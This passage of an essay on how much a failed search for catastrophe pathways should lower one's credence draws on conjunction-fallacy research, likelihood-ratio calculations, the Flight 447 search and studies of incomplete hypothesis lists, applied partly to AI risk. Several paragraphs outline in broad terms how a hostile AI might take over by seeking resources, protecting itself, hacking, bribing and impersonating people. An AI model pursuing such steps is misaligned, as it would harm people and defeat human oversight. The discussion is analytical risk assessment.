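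In an older example that Nintil discusses, someone in the 10th century who listed every way to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning. The essay replies that air conditioning depended on physics unknown at the time, and that we now roughly know the laws of physics. That is a fair reason to reject pathways that need new laws, but a weaker reason to reject pathways that need a new discovery, since physicists in 1935 also knew a great deal and still lacked the most important fact.

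### Stories that seem too likely

Requiring more detail may not make the standard stricter, because detail can make a bad pathway more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, because a conjunction is a claim that two things are both true.

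The same thing happened with forecasts. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension at 0.47%. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, although a suspension with a specified cause can't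 be more probable than a suspension from any cause.

Some psychologists don't accept that these answers are irrational. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* notes that the field still has no generally accepted explanation. Some researchers think people judge by resemblance, others that they misunderstand the wording, and others that they use rules of thumb that work well in ordinary life. The effect also varies with the example. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a replication with 1,032 participants, found it for Linda but not for a second character, James.

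A study of doctors is closer to the problem of judging a pathway, because its events happen in sequence. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, described cases to 215 physicians. In one, a baby was lying badly during labour, and a normal delivery required the baby to turn and then be born successfully from the new position. The physicians estimated the chance of each step and of the whole sequence, and 78.1% rated the sequence at least as likely as one of its steps. To try to prevent this mistake, the researchers asked a new group of obstetricians to estimate the two steps first, but this made no significant difference (70.3% made the mistake, compared with 74.6% before). Only one of the 215 physicians gave an estimate for the sequence equal to the product of the estimates for the two steps.

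After writing down the steps of a pathway, the searcher has to multiply their probabilities rather than judge how likely the story feels. They should also estimate the outcome's probability before hearing the story, because Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable event that could happen in many unlikely ways.

### Multiplying a pathway away

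People who do multiply can go wrong in the other direction. In the summer of 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. According to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, he gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one and multiplied, which comes to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

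Scientific American attributes the forecast to ignoring dependence between the hurdles. A candidate who has cleared five of them is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. If the chances had risen from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, their product would have been 14%. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* attributes the forecast more to bias in reading the evidence as it came in. A single surprise isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and events with a probability of 1.6% do sometimes happen.

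Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy, and Kaufman quotes his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. People judge how likely a later stage is from how things look today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. They forget other possible routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate, which gives a sceptic a motive to list more.

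Reluctance to use extreme numbers can make the final estimate much too low. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%, divided into two dozen steps that must all be true. Someone who gives each step a confident-sounding 95% ends up with 29%. Getting the right answer would require giving each step 99.6%, which few people would feel able to do.

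Kaufman was defending his own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive a frozen person. Yudkowsky had used it as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. He saw only one serious route to revival, and he had wanted the estimate to come out high enough for him to sign up. He granted that it is hard to imagine a surprising success as vividly as one would experience it. But businesses regularly estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the total. That defence is sound for a business with records of each step, but it gives less support to multiplying where nobody has records.

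One commenter on the dialogue coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that multiplying conditional probabilities is itself a mistake. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so errors come from the numbers people put into it or from treating an optional stage as necessary.

Pessimists can misuse it too. In the dialogue, one character argues that humanity must solve two dozen separate problems on the first try to survive advanced AI, and the other asks whether this isn't the same fallacy. Harms gives a simpler case. Someone who thinks 99% sounds about right for humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year will calculate a 63% chance of disaster within a century, without having learned anything about AI.

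Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog commits the fallacy with his five stages. Bentham's Bulldog had expected this charge and answered that he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier escapes had failed, and that people who forget to multiply also make errors. He seems right about this, although nobody can check whether he adjusted his numbers enough. Harms is more persuasive that the stages leave out some routes to catastrophe. A single hostile system might do terrible harm in a world where most AI is safe, or people might gradually lose power because they have to rely on AI to keep up with their competitors. Neither route fits easily into the five stages, so the 2.6% is best read as an estimate for one family of pathways.

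A searcher who accepts only pathways that are likely to happen could reject every pathway to a likely catastrophe. A hundred independent pathways with a probability of 0.1% each give a nearly 10% chance that at least one of them happens. "Plausible" should therefore mean that the pathway would lead to the catastrophe if someone followed it. The searcher should estimate separately how likely anyone is to follow it.

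### How concrete an AI scenario should be

Many sceptics want an AI scenario with names, methods and dates, and some worried researchers refuse to supply one. The sceptics have good reasons to ask, because critics can't check a vague scenario and governments can't act to prevent it. Nintil says that many people dismiss AI risk because the usual scenarios contain science fiction. In Yudkowsky's scenario, for example, an AI orders custom-made proteins by email and has someone mix them to form the beginnings of a factory for microscopic machines.

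The essay's remedy is to exclude what readers find hardest to believe: advanced nanotechnology, AI that rapidly improves itself, and powers of persuasion beyond those of the best human con artist. The system keeps its speed, memory and skill at planning, which the essay argues are enough to make it dangerous. If so, the pathway is hard to dismiss, because it meets a strict standard. But if the essay had found no pathway, readers could have concluded little about AI that does have the excluded abilities. A strict standard is therefore useful for persuading doubters by finding a pathway, but a bad choice for seeking reassurance from a failed search.

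One objection to the demand is Soares's view that the details don't matter. Nintil illustrates this kind of view with the Go program AlphaGo, whose opponents could be sure they would lose without knowing which moves would beat them. Any particular story is also almost certainly wrong in its details. A critic who refutes one detail may think they have refuted the danger, and a reader who enjoys the story may believe it too readily, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. Both reactions are reasons not to treat one scenario as the whole case.

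These points don't justify offering no scenario at all. Nintil replies that the broad steps are easier to foresee than the exact plan. A hostile AI would try to get resources and protect itself, probably starting with hacking, bribery and impersonation, and eventually it would need people or robots to act for it. Critics can examine each of those steps without knowing the whole plan.

Optimists can meet the same demand. After many of her objections to the argument for AI risk, Grace describes what the world might look like if the objection were correct. In one description, AI systems trade shares, direct traffic and make Walmart more profitable, and none tries to take over the world, because they imitate someone doing a job rather than pursue one goal at any cost. A person who requires a step-by-step account of disaster but accepts "we'll find a way to control it" is holding the two outcomes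 to different standards.

For a search about AI, a reasonable compromise is to require at least one possible method for every broad step, but not an exact plan. The searcher might write down that the event is a permanent loss of human control by 2060, and that a pathway counts if known science allows a method for each step and specialists in the relevant fields can't show that any step would fail. The pathway may rely on technology that doesn't exist yet, provided the searcher names what people or machines would first have to invent. A searcher who can't name a method for a step should record which one, because missing a method only for the last step is a different result from having no idea where to begin.

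## Calculating the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding no plausible pathway if the catastrophe will happen, divided by the probability of finding none if it won't. Neither probability is easy to estimate directly, but both can be calculated from simpler quantities.

If the catastrophe will happen, a real pathway to it must exist. The search finds one with probability d, the detection rate, so it fails with probability 1 − d.

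If the catastrophe will not happen, a real pathway may still exist without anyone following it to the end. The probability of this is e, the unused-pathway rate. The search succeeds only if there is such a pathway and the searcher finds it, which has probability e × d, so it fails with probability 1 − e × d. Dividing the two failure probabilities gives:

likelihood ratio = (1 − d) ÷ (1 − e × d)

In the lost keys example, e was zero, so the ratio equalled the miss rate. The formula assumes that the searcher never accepts a pathway that would not work, and that unused pathways are as easy to find as those that end in disaster. Neither assumption is quite true, but the simple version is the best place to start.

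Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in a catastrophe. Their search would find a real pathway half the time, and they think there is a 10% chance that a pathway exists even if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Their search fails 50% of the time if the catastrophe is coming and 95% of the time if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.53. The odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:17, and the credence falls to 5.5%. The table gives the credence after a failed search for other values, all from a prior of 10%, with the likelihood ratio in brackets.

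| | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | 9.2% (0.91) | 9.5% (0.95) | 9.9% (0.99) |
| d = 0.5 | 5.5% (0.53) | 6.9% (0.67) | 9.2% (0.91) |
| d = 0.9 | 1.2% (0.11) | 2.0% (0.18) | 5.5% (0.53) |

If a search would find only one real pathway in ten, its failure is weak evidence against the catastrophe in every column. If it would find nine in ten, its failure is strong evidence when e is low, but when e is 0.9 it is no stronger than the failure of a search half as good when e is 0.1.

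### When a pathway would exist either way

Nuclear war is a case where e is close to 1. The warheads and missiles exist in peaceful years too, so a route to war exists even if nobody takes it. Someone who looked for a route and found none should conclude mainly that they are bad at looking. Finding one would barely change their credence in war either. The likelihood ratio for a find is d ÷ (e × d), which is 1 ÷ e, and at e = 0.9 that raises a credence of 10% only to 11%. They are unsure whether anyone will start the war, and looking for pathways doesn't help them answer that.

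Few people have a figure for e, but they can calculate it from their credence in the catastrophe, c, and their credence that a real pathway exists, x:

e = (x − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If c is 10%, an x of 19% gives an e of 0.1, and an x of 91% gives an e of 0.9. Bentham's Bulldog puts extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, and gives a hostile AI that has got past every safeguard an 80% chance of being able to defeat humanity. If 80% is also his credence that a working method exists, his e is about 0.79. If he then ran a search that had a 50% chance of finding a method if one exists, and it failed, his credence in extinction should fall only from 2.6% to 2.2%.

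Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for cheap and easy ways to destroy the world, and lists four hopes for escaping them: that none exist, that a superintelligent AI will fail to discover them, that safeguards will stop people from learning them, and that nobody will be both willing and able to use them. Anyone whose optimism depends on there being no recipes has a low e, and should lower their credence in catastrophe a lot after a thorough search fails. Anyone who relies on safeguards or human restraint has a high e. One person of each kind could start at 10%, do the same excellent search, agree about its quality, and rightly finish at 1.2% and 5.5% respectively.

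### Accepting pathways that would not work

Searchers also make the opposite mistake and accept a pathway that would fail in practice. Let g, the false-find rate, be the probability that this happens during a search, and suppose it is the same whether or not the catastrophe is coming and doesn't depend on whether the searcher also finds a real pathway. A search now comes back empty only if it finds no real pathway and accepts no false one. Both failure probabilities shrink by the same factor, and g cancels:

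(1 − d)(1 − g) ÷ (1 − e × d)(1 − g) = (1 − d) ÷ (1 − e × d)

A searcher's gullibility is therefore no reason to discount their failure. It is an excellent reason to discount their success, because the ratio for a find becomes:

[1 − (1 − d)(1 − g)] ÷ [1 − (1 − e × d)(1 − g)]

When d = 0.5 and e = 0.1, finding a pathway has a likelihood ratio of 10 if the searcher never accepts a false one (g = 0). This raises a credence in the catastrophe from 10% to 53%. If g = 0.5, the ratio is about 1.4 and the credence rises only to 14%.

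Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, found the same asymmetry in searches for extraterrestrial life. They compared the hypothesis that life exists at some unknown fraction of the places astronomers might examine with the hypothesis that it exists at none. If an instrument never misses life and examines one place, an empty result halves the odds that life exists, however often the instrument gives false alarms. A detection multiplies the odds by about 50 if false alarms occur 1% of the time, but by only 5.5 if they occur 10% of the time.

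In practice, a searcher's strictness affects both d and g. A strict searcher might have a detection rate (d) of 0.2 and a rate of accepting false pathways (g) of 0.02, while an easily persuaded one might have rates of 0.6 and 0.5. If e is 0.1, finding a pathway has a likelihood ratio of 5.5 for the strict searcher and 1.5 for the easily persuaded one. Failing to find one has a ratio of 0.82 for the strict searcher and 0.43 for the easily persuaded one, so a failed search is more reassuring when the searcher is easily persuaded.

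The cancellation fails if false finds are more common in one case than in the other. For example, if a catastrophe is coming because some technology is advancing quickly, that technology may also lead searchers to more pathways that look plausible but would not work. These extra false finds would make an empty result less likely if the catastrophe is coming, and therefore stronger evidence against it.

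### When people block the pathways they find

A more serious problem is that people act on what they find. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had vaguely wondered whether mirror cells might be dangerous. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. The New York Times (2024) reported that he took his worry to Open Philanthropy, which funds research on threats such as pandemics. Open Philanthropy brought together people who were trying to build mirror cells with immunologists and other biologists.

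In December 2024 the group published a warning in *Science* that mirror bacteria might resist many of the body's defences. Some of them write in Think Global Health that the warning came at least a decade before anyone could build such an organism. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had worked on mirror cells, now opposes making them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

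If the warning about mirror bacteria works, nobody will follow that pathway, and any biological catastrophe that does happen will be more likely to start with something nobody warned about. Nielsen argues more generally that a strong enough case for a danger tends to change what people do, and so to avert the danger. *The bullseye framework*, a sceptic's case against AI doom, applies this idea to a failed AI takeover, after which people would know the plan that was tried and watch AI systems more closely.

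People get hurt by dangers they haven't prepared for. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*).

The detection rate may therefore be lower in futures that end in catastrophe. Write d₁ for the detection rate if the catastrophe will happen, and d₀ for the probability that the search finds an unused pathway, given that there is one. The ratio becomes:

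(1 − d₁) ÷ (1 − e × d₀)

A failed search lowers credence only if d₁ is greater than e × d₀. If d₁ is 0.2, d₀ is 0.8 and e is 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33, so a failed search raises a credence of 10% to 12.9%.

Counting possible futures makes this result less strange. Out of 1,000 futures that fit these numbers, 100 end in catastrophe, and the search finds a pathway in 20 of those. Another 450 contain a pathway but don't end in catastrophe, and the search finds it in 360 of those. So the search succeeds in 380 futures, of which 20 (5.3%) end in catastrophe, and fails in 620, of which 80 (12.9%) do.

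Anyone who treats failing to find a pathway as a reason to worry more has to accept that finding one would lower their credence, here from 10% to 5%. Earl Warren could not have accepted in 1942 that finding sabotage should make him worry less about it. Few people who worry about AI say that finding a pathway would make them worry less.

The reversal also requires people to be very good at acting on warnings. In these 1,000 futures, a pathway leads to catastrophe 47% of the time if the search misses it and 5% of the time if the search finds it. People may also do harm when they act on a warning. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI might go wrong, points out that measures against one scenario can make another worse. For example, restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies might keep it from terrorists but concentrate power in very few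 hands.

Publishing a pathway might give somebody the idea of following it. If this made found pathways more likely to lead to disaster than unfound ones, the two detection rates would swap. With d₁ at 0.8 and d₀ at 0.2, a failed search would lower the credence from 10% to 2.4%.

The blocking effect can weaken the evidence from a private search, even though the search itself changes nothing in the world. If other people have already found and dealt with the obvious dangers, a catastrophe that still happens will probably come by a hard-to-find route, which an amateur searching for an evening will probably miss.

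### Many pathways

There may be several ways for a catastrophe to happen, and a search needs to find only one of them. If the search has a probability s of finding each of k pathways, independently of the others, it misses them all with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. When s is 0.2, the miss rate is 0.8 for one pathway and 0.33 for five. With e at 0.1, a failed search then lowers a credence of 10% to 8.3% if there is one possible pathway and to 3.8% if there are five.

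Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI say there are many routes to catastrophe. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), wrote that "most of the outcome space is full of AGI (artificial general intelligence) ruin" and put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the institute that Soares leads, makes a related claim about abilities, that AI could have many separate advantages over people, such as speed, any one of which would be enough for it to outperform them quickly.

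Anyone who thinks there are many routes to a catastrophe should expect a competent search to find one. If there were 20 independent routes and a search had a 20% chance of finding each, it would find at least one about 99% of the time. Someone who believed this, had a credence of 90% in the catastrophe and took e to be 0.1 would have to lower that credence to about 10% if the search failed.

Soares has two consistent ways to avoid this. He can say that each route is very hard to find. If a searcher has an independent 1% chance of finding each of twenty routes, the chance of finding at least one is only 18%. Or Soares can say that the routes are hard to find for a shared reason, such as depending on undiscovered science, so that a searcher who misses one will probably miss the rest. Without one of these explanations, "there are countless ways it could happen" and "of course nobody can name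 one" count against each other.

As in the no-alternatives argument, failing to find a pathway also changes the searcher's estimate of how many there are. Kachoyan (2016), in *If you don’t find anything, is there really nothing there?*, gives an example with hidden objects. Before the search, there is a 25% chance that the area is empty, and the expected number of objects is two. The searcher has a 50% chance of detecting each object. When the searcher detects none, the chance that the area is empty rises to 56%. On the same assumptions, the chance of exactly one object rises from 25% to 28%, while the chance of two or more drops from 50% to 16%. Failure counts most heavily against there being many objects, because the searcher would probably have detected at least one of them.

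Kachoyan also notes that finding and removing objects doesn't always reduce the number one should expect to remain, because each find suggests that the area held more than one had thought. This matters for the blocking effect. If the searcher finds one object and removes it, Kachoyan's formula gives a 58% chance that at least one more is hidden there, compared with 44% after finding nothing.

If dangerous pathways are like this, finding one should still raise one's credence in a catastrophe, even when people block it completely. Finding and blocking a pathway lowers that credence only if there are very few pathways, or if the discovery makes people more careful in general, as when a scare about one experiment leads to rules for a whole field.

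### Searching again

If searches for a pathway were independent, their miss rates would multiply. Ten searches that each had a 30% chance of finding an existing pathway would all miss it only 2.8% of the time. With e at 0.1, ten failures would lower a credence of 10% to 0.35%.

But people who look for pathways read the same papers, train in the same fields and imagine the same weapons, so they tend to overlook the same things. Let u, the undiscoverable share, be the probability that a real pathway, if there is one, is of a kind these searchers could not find however often they looked. Let s now be the chance that a single search finds a pathway if it is of any other kind. After n failures:

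miss rate = u + (1 − u) × (1 − s)ⁿ

If u is 0.4 and s is 0.5, a single search again has a 30% chance of success. You can't tell from the success rate of single searches whether the searches are independent, because the difference appears only as failures accumulate. The table starts from a credence of 10% and uses an e of 0.1.

| Failed searches | Miss rate if independent | Credence | Miss rate if u = 0.4 | Credence |
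|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.4% | 0.70 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 5.4% | 0.55 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.0% | 0.42 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.35% | 0.40 | 4.5% |

With an undiscoverable share of 0.4, the credence never falls below 4.5%, no matter how many searches fail. The floor is 2.4% if the share is 0.2 and 8.3% if it is 0.8. A searcher who is unsure of the share can use an average, which is 0.4 if they think 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely.

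Kipping and Wright think nobody can state a detection rate for aliens who might be hiding, because nobody knows how well they could hide. If they could hide perfectly, u would be 1 and we would learn nothing from the search. There may be similar reasons to set u high for an AI more capable than the people looking for a pathway.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) derives the same formula for a computer test of whether a number is prime. Each run catches a number that isn't prime at least three times in four, so repeated runs should make the risk of error as small as anyone likes. However, a cosmic ray may have altered the program in memory so that it accepts every number. The chance of this after a month is about 2.6 in 10 trillion, and more runs can't reduce the risk of error below that. This is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk that cryptographers usually accept.

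#### The search for Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Investigators knew the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position. Two ships listened for a month for the sound beacons on its flight recorders, and teams scanned parts of the seabed with sonar in 2009 and 2010, but none of them found the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they calculated where to look next. They started with 75,000 possible locations, multiplied the weight of each by the probability that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

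Stone and colleagues allowed for hidden failures from the start. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days without seeing any, which should have been very unlikely, so the team gave a probability of 0.7 to the possibility that something unknown to them had made this search useless. The miss rate for each location was then 0.7 + 0.3q, where q was the miss rate they had calculated. This has the same form as the formula for repeated searches, with u = 0.7.

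Each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working one nearby. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships would hear at least one 92% of the time. If both always survived or failed together, the figure would be 72%. Stone and colleagues settled on 77%. Because they still had doubts, they drew a second map assuming that neither beacon had worked.

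In April 2011 searchers found the wreck within a week. It lay in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly, at a position the second map had marked as highly probable. Both beacons had apparently failed. Welsh (2014) observed in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out that area.

In their *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone and colleagues repeated that they should have jointly estimated the location of the wreck and the failure of the beacons. Someone searching for pathways can make a joint estimate by dividing their credence into three parts. With a prior of 10%, an e of 0.1 and a u of 0.4, they begin with 11.4% on a pathway they could find, 7.6% on one they couldn't, and 81% on there being none. After ten failures, the first figure is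 almost zero, the second is 8.6% and the third is 91%. Their credence in a hidden pathway has risen slightly, but their credence in there being any pathway has fallen from 19% to 8.6%.

An eleventh search by similar people would barely change these figures. Asking people who don't share their blind spot would be more informative, just as sonar could detect the wreck whether or not its beacons worked.

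#### Too many failures

A long series of identical results can be suspicious. Gunn and colleagues consider witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. If there is even a 1% chance that the police biased the line-up toward the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three witnesses agree, and it never reaches 95%. Similarly, under ancient Jewish law, a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict.

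This can happen with failed searches too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a group of searchers would reject any pathway. Otherwise, each of their searches has a 50% chance of finding a real pathway and a 20% chance of accepting a false one. With e at 0.1, five failures lower a credence of 10% to 2.0%, but after 20 failures it is back up to 8.5%. Open-minded searchers would almost certainly have raised at least one false alarm by then, so the lack of any suggests that these searchers would have dismissed whatever they thought of, in which case their failures are no evidence against the catastrophe. Here g no longer cancels, because the false-find rate is uncertain.

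Arguments can overlap, just as searches can. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post by a sceptic, counts all the weak arguments for doom together as only one doubling of the odds, because most of them rephrase one argument. That is reasonable, but sceptics who discount arguments this way should apply the same discount to their own failed searches, many of which cover the same few scenarios.

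### Failures that the prior already includes

Before applying the likelihood ratio, a searcher should check whether their prior already reflects the failure to find a pathway. Someone who put their credence in an AI catastrophe at 10% after years of hearing that nobody could describe a convincing pathway has probably already lowered it for that reason. If they now read through the same debate, find no pathway and multiply their odds by 0.53, they count the same failure twice. Their credence would have been about 17% before accounting for the failure and 10% after, so the 5.5% they arrive at is too low.

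Kipping and Wright point out that a prior may be the result of earlier experiments, in which case the likelihood ratio should measure only what the new experiment adds. Stone and colleagues did this in the search for Flight 447, using the result of each stage as the prior for the next so that every failure counted once.

The mistake is especially easy to make when the prior comes from someone else. A reader who adopts Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% has also adopted whatever Hinton concluded from his own attempts to imagine how things might go wrong. If the reader then spends an evening looking for the same kinds of pathway, that is close to the eleventh search by similar people, which at a u of 0.4 would lower the odds by less than a tenth of one per cent. The reader should either start from the credence they would have had before hearing of any search, or count only the parts of their own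 search that nobody had tried.

### Finds that nobody publishes

People who rely on other people's searches must consider whether they would hear if one succeeded. Nielsen describes this difficulty as a paradox, because the most direct way to prove that a danger exists is to describe in detail how to bring it about, and a good enough description creates the danger. He had heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never explain convincingly how things would go wrong. He sympathised, but was glad of the vagueness.

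The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it" (Nielsen, 2025, *ASI existential risk*). McPhee published Taylor's remarks without the design, but they still prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own.

If specialists who find a real pathway publish it with probability w, the public detection rate is d × w. For example, if their search would find a real pathway half the time and they would publish only one in five of those they found, the public detection rate is 0.1. If e is also 0.1 and nothing is published, an outsider's credence should fall from 10% to 9.2%. Specialists who found nothing should lower their own credence from 10% to 5.5%, because they know the result of the search.

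Secrecy also distorts which pathways reach the public. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria could speak openly because nobody would be able to build them for at least ten years. A method that someone could use next month is much more likely to stay secret. Public lists of pathways therefore probably contain too many distant dangers and too few immediate ones, so the lack of a published pathway is weaker evidence against a catastrophe in the next few years than against one in the next few decades.

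A change from publishing to silence can be evidence of danger, but ordinary silence is not, because specialists who have found nothing are silent too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. He was right about the Americans and the British. The missing papers were informative because physicists had published freely until shortly before and would probably have continued if they had found nothing worth hiding.

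## Estimating how often real pathways are missed

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires a detection rate, but most people who have searched for a pathway and found none have only a feeling about how thorough they were. Psychologists have tested how accurate that feeling is in experiments where they knew what people had left off a list. Engineers, mathematicians and programmers have sometimes learned years later what their own searches missed. A group can also measure its own detection rate, but only on problems where somebody knows or can estimate the answer.

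### A fault tree with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with each broad cause split into narrower ones. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus a last branch for all other problems. Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and divided them among the branches. Some students saw a tree with three branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

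Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "other", but they put only 14% there. The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table uses the results that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears*. Its last column shows how much of the missing share people moved to "other".

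| Group and missing branches | "Other" should be | "Other" was | Part restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

In Slovic and colleagues' data, the mechanics restored about two fifths of what was missing, while students with the same tree restored only a sixth. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which understates this difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

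In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This result is the most relevant to missed pathways. A person who can see only a few routes to a disaster will tend to think it unlikely, even after a warning that the list is incomplete.

Nobody compared the answers in the experiment with repair records, so the figures in the "should be" column are only what other participants thought. Some students may have put a missing cause under a branch they could still see, such as a bad starter cable under "battery", which would make the error look larger than it was. The researchers also supplied the list, whereas someone searching for pathways to a catastrophe has to write one.

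### How complete people think their own lists are

Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980), in *Hypothesis Generation*, reported three years of experiments in which people wrote the lists of hypotheses themselves. In the most useful experiments, participants learned which courses a University of Oklahoma student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The researchers had 166,858 enrolment records, so they could calculate the probability that a list included the student's actual major, which is a detection rate for an easy problem.

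It averaged 33.5% for people working alone and 42.7% for groups of four who discussed the problem. When the researchers merged the lists of four people who had worked separately, the figure was 54%, so the groups seem to have lost some ideas by discussing the problem. Merged lists kept improving until they included ideas from 15 to 20 people.

These figures also give a rough measure of shared blind spots. If the four separate lists had been independent, at least one would have contained the answer 80% of the time. The repeated-search formula, fitted to the results for one person and for four, gives an undiscoverable share of about 0.45. That is probably too high. Pooling more lists still turned up more answers, so some of the answers counted as undiscoverable were only hard to think of. The researchers had also told people to leave out any subject with less than a 2% chance, so any list that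 followed this instruction was incomplete.

The professional advisers who helped students choose courses did little better. In a separate experiment, their lists contained the right answer 50.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for a perfect list under the 2% rule. When a computer suggested further subjects, the figure rose to 60.3%, so the advisers could often recognise a good answer they had failed to think of.

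Another experiment asked mechanics and students to list possible causes of a described car fault. The two groups did about equally well, naming roughly 3.4 causes per problem. All the participants together named 17.8 per problem, and the true total, estimated with a mathematical model, was 21.5. The average person had therefore thought of about 16% of the possible causes. That figure may understate how well people did, because the researchers could not tell which causes were likely, and a mechanic who names the three most common faults may have covered most of the probability.

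People did not notice how much they had left out. Participants in the car experiment estimated the probability that their own lists contained the true cause. If all those estimates had been right, the probabilities of the causes on the pooled list would have added up to 5.04, when they cannot exceed 1. In the experiments on students' majors, people were even more overconfident about lists they had written than about lists the researchers gave them. Gettys and colleagues think people leave items out and are then overconfident because they can't recall the missing items, either when writing the list or when judging it.

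After a failed search, the searcher's sense of having covered everything is therefore almost worthless as a measure of the detection rate. The Oklahoma figures are a better starting point. With a prior of 10% and an unused-pathway rate of 0.1, a detection rate of 33.5% lowers the credence to 7.1%, and a rate of 54% lowers it to 5.1%.

Gettys and colleagues also found that the first suggestion people hear can bias which other possibilities they think of. They described an unknown place where people spend little time, which has unusual smells and opens only in business hours. Participants who first heard that it might be a bakery tended to add restaurants and flower shops, while those who heard that it might be a dump tended to add chemical plants and public toilets. Asking people for a place that fitted the description "for another reason" almost removed the bias. Someone who first reads a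 scenario about an engineered virus will probably think of more viruses, and can easily try the same remedy by looking for something that could cause a catastrophe for another reason.

### Splitting up "something else"

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Listing the possibilities an event includes, which psychologists call unpacking, usually raises the probability people give it.

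Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The average for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

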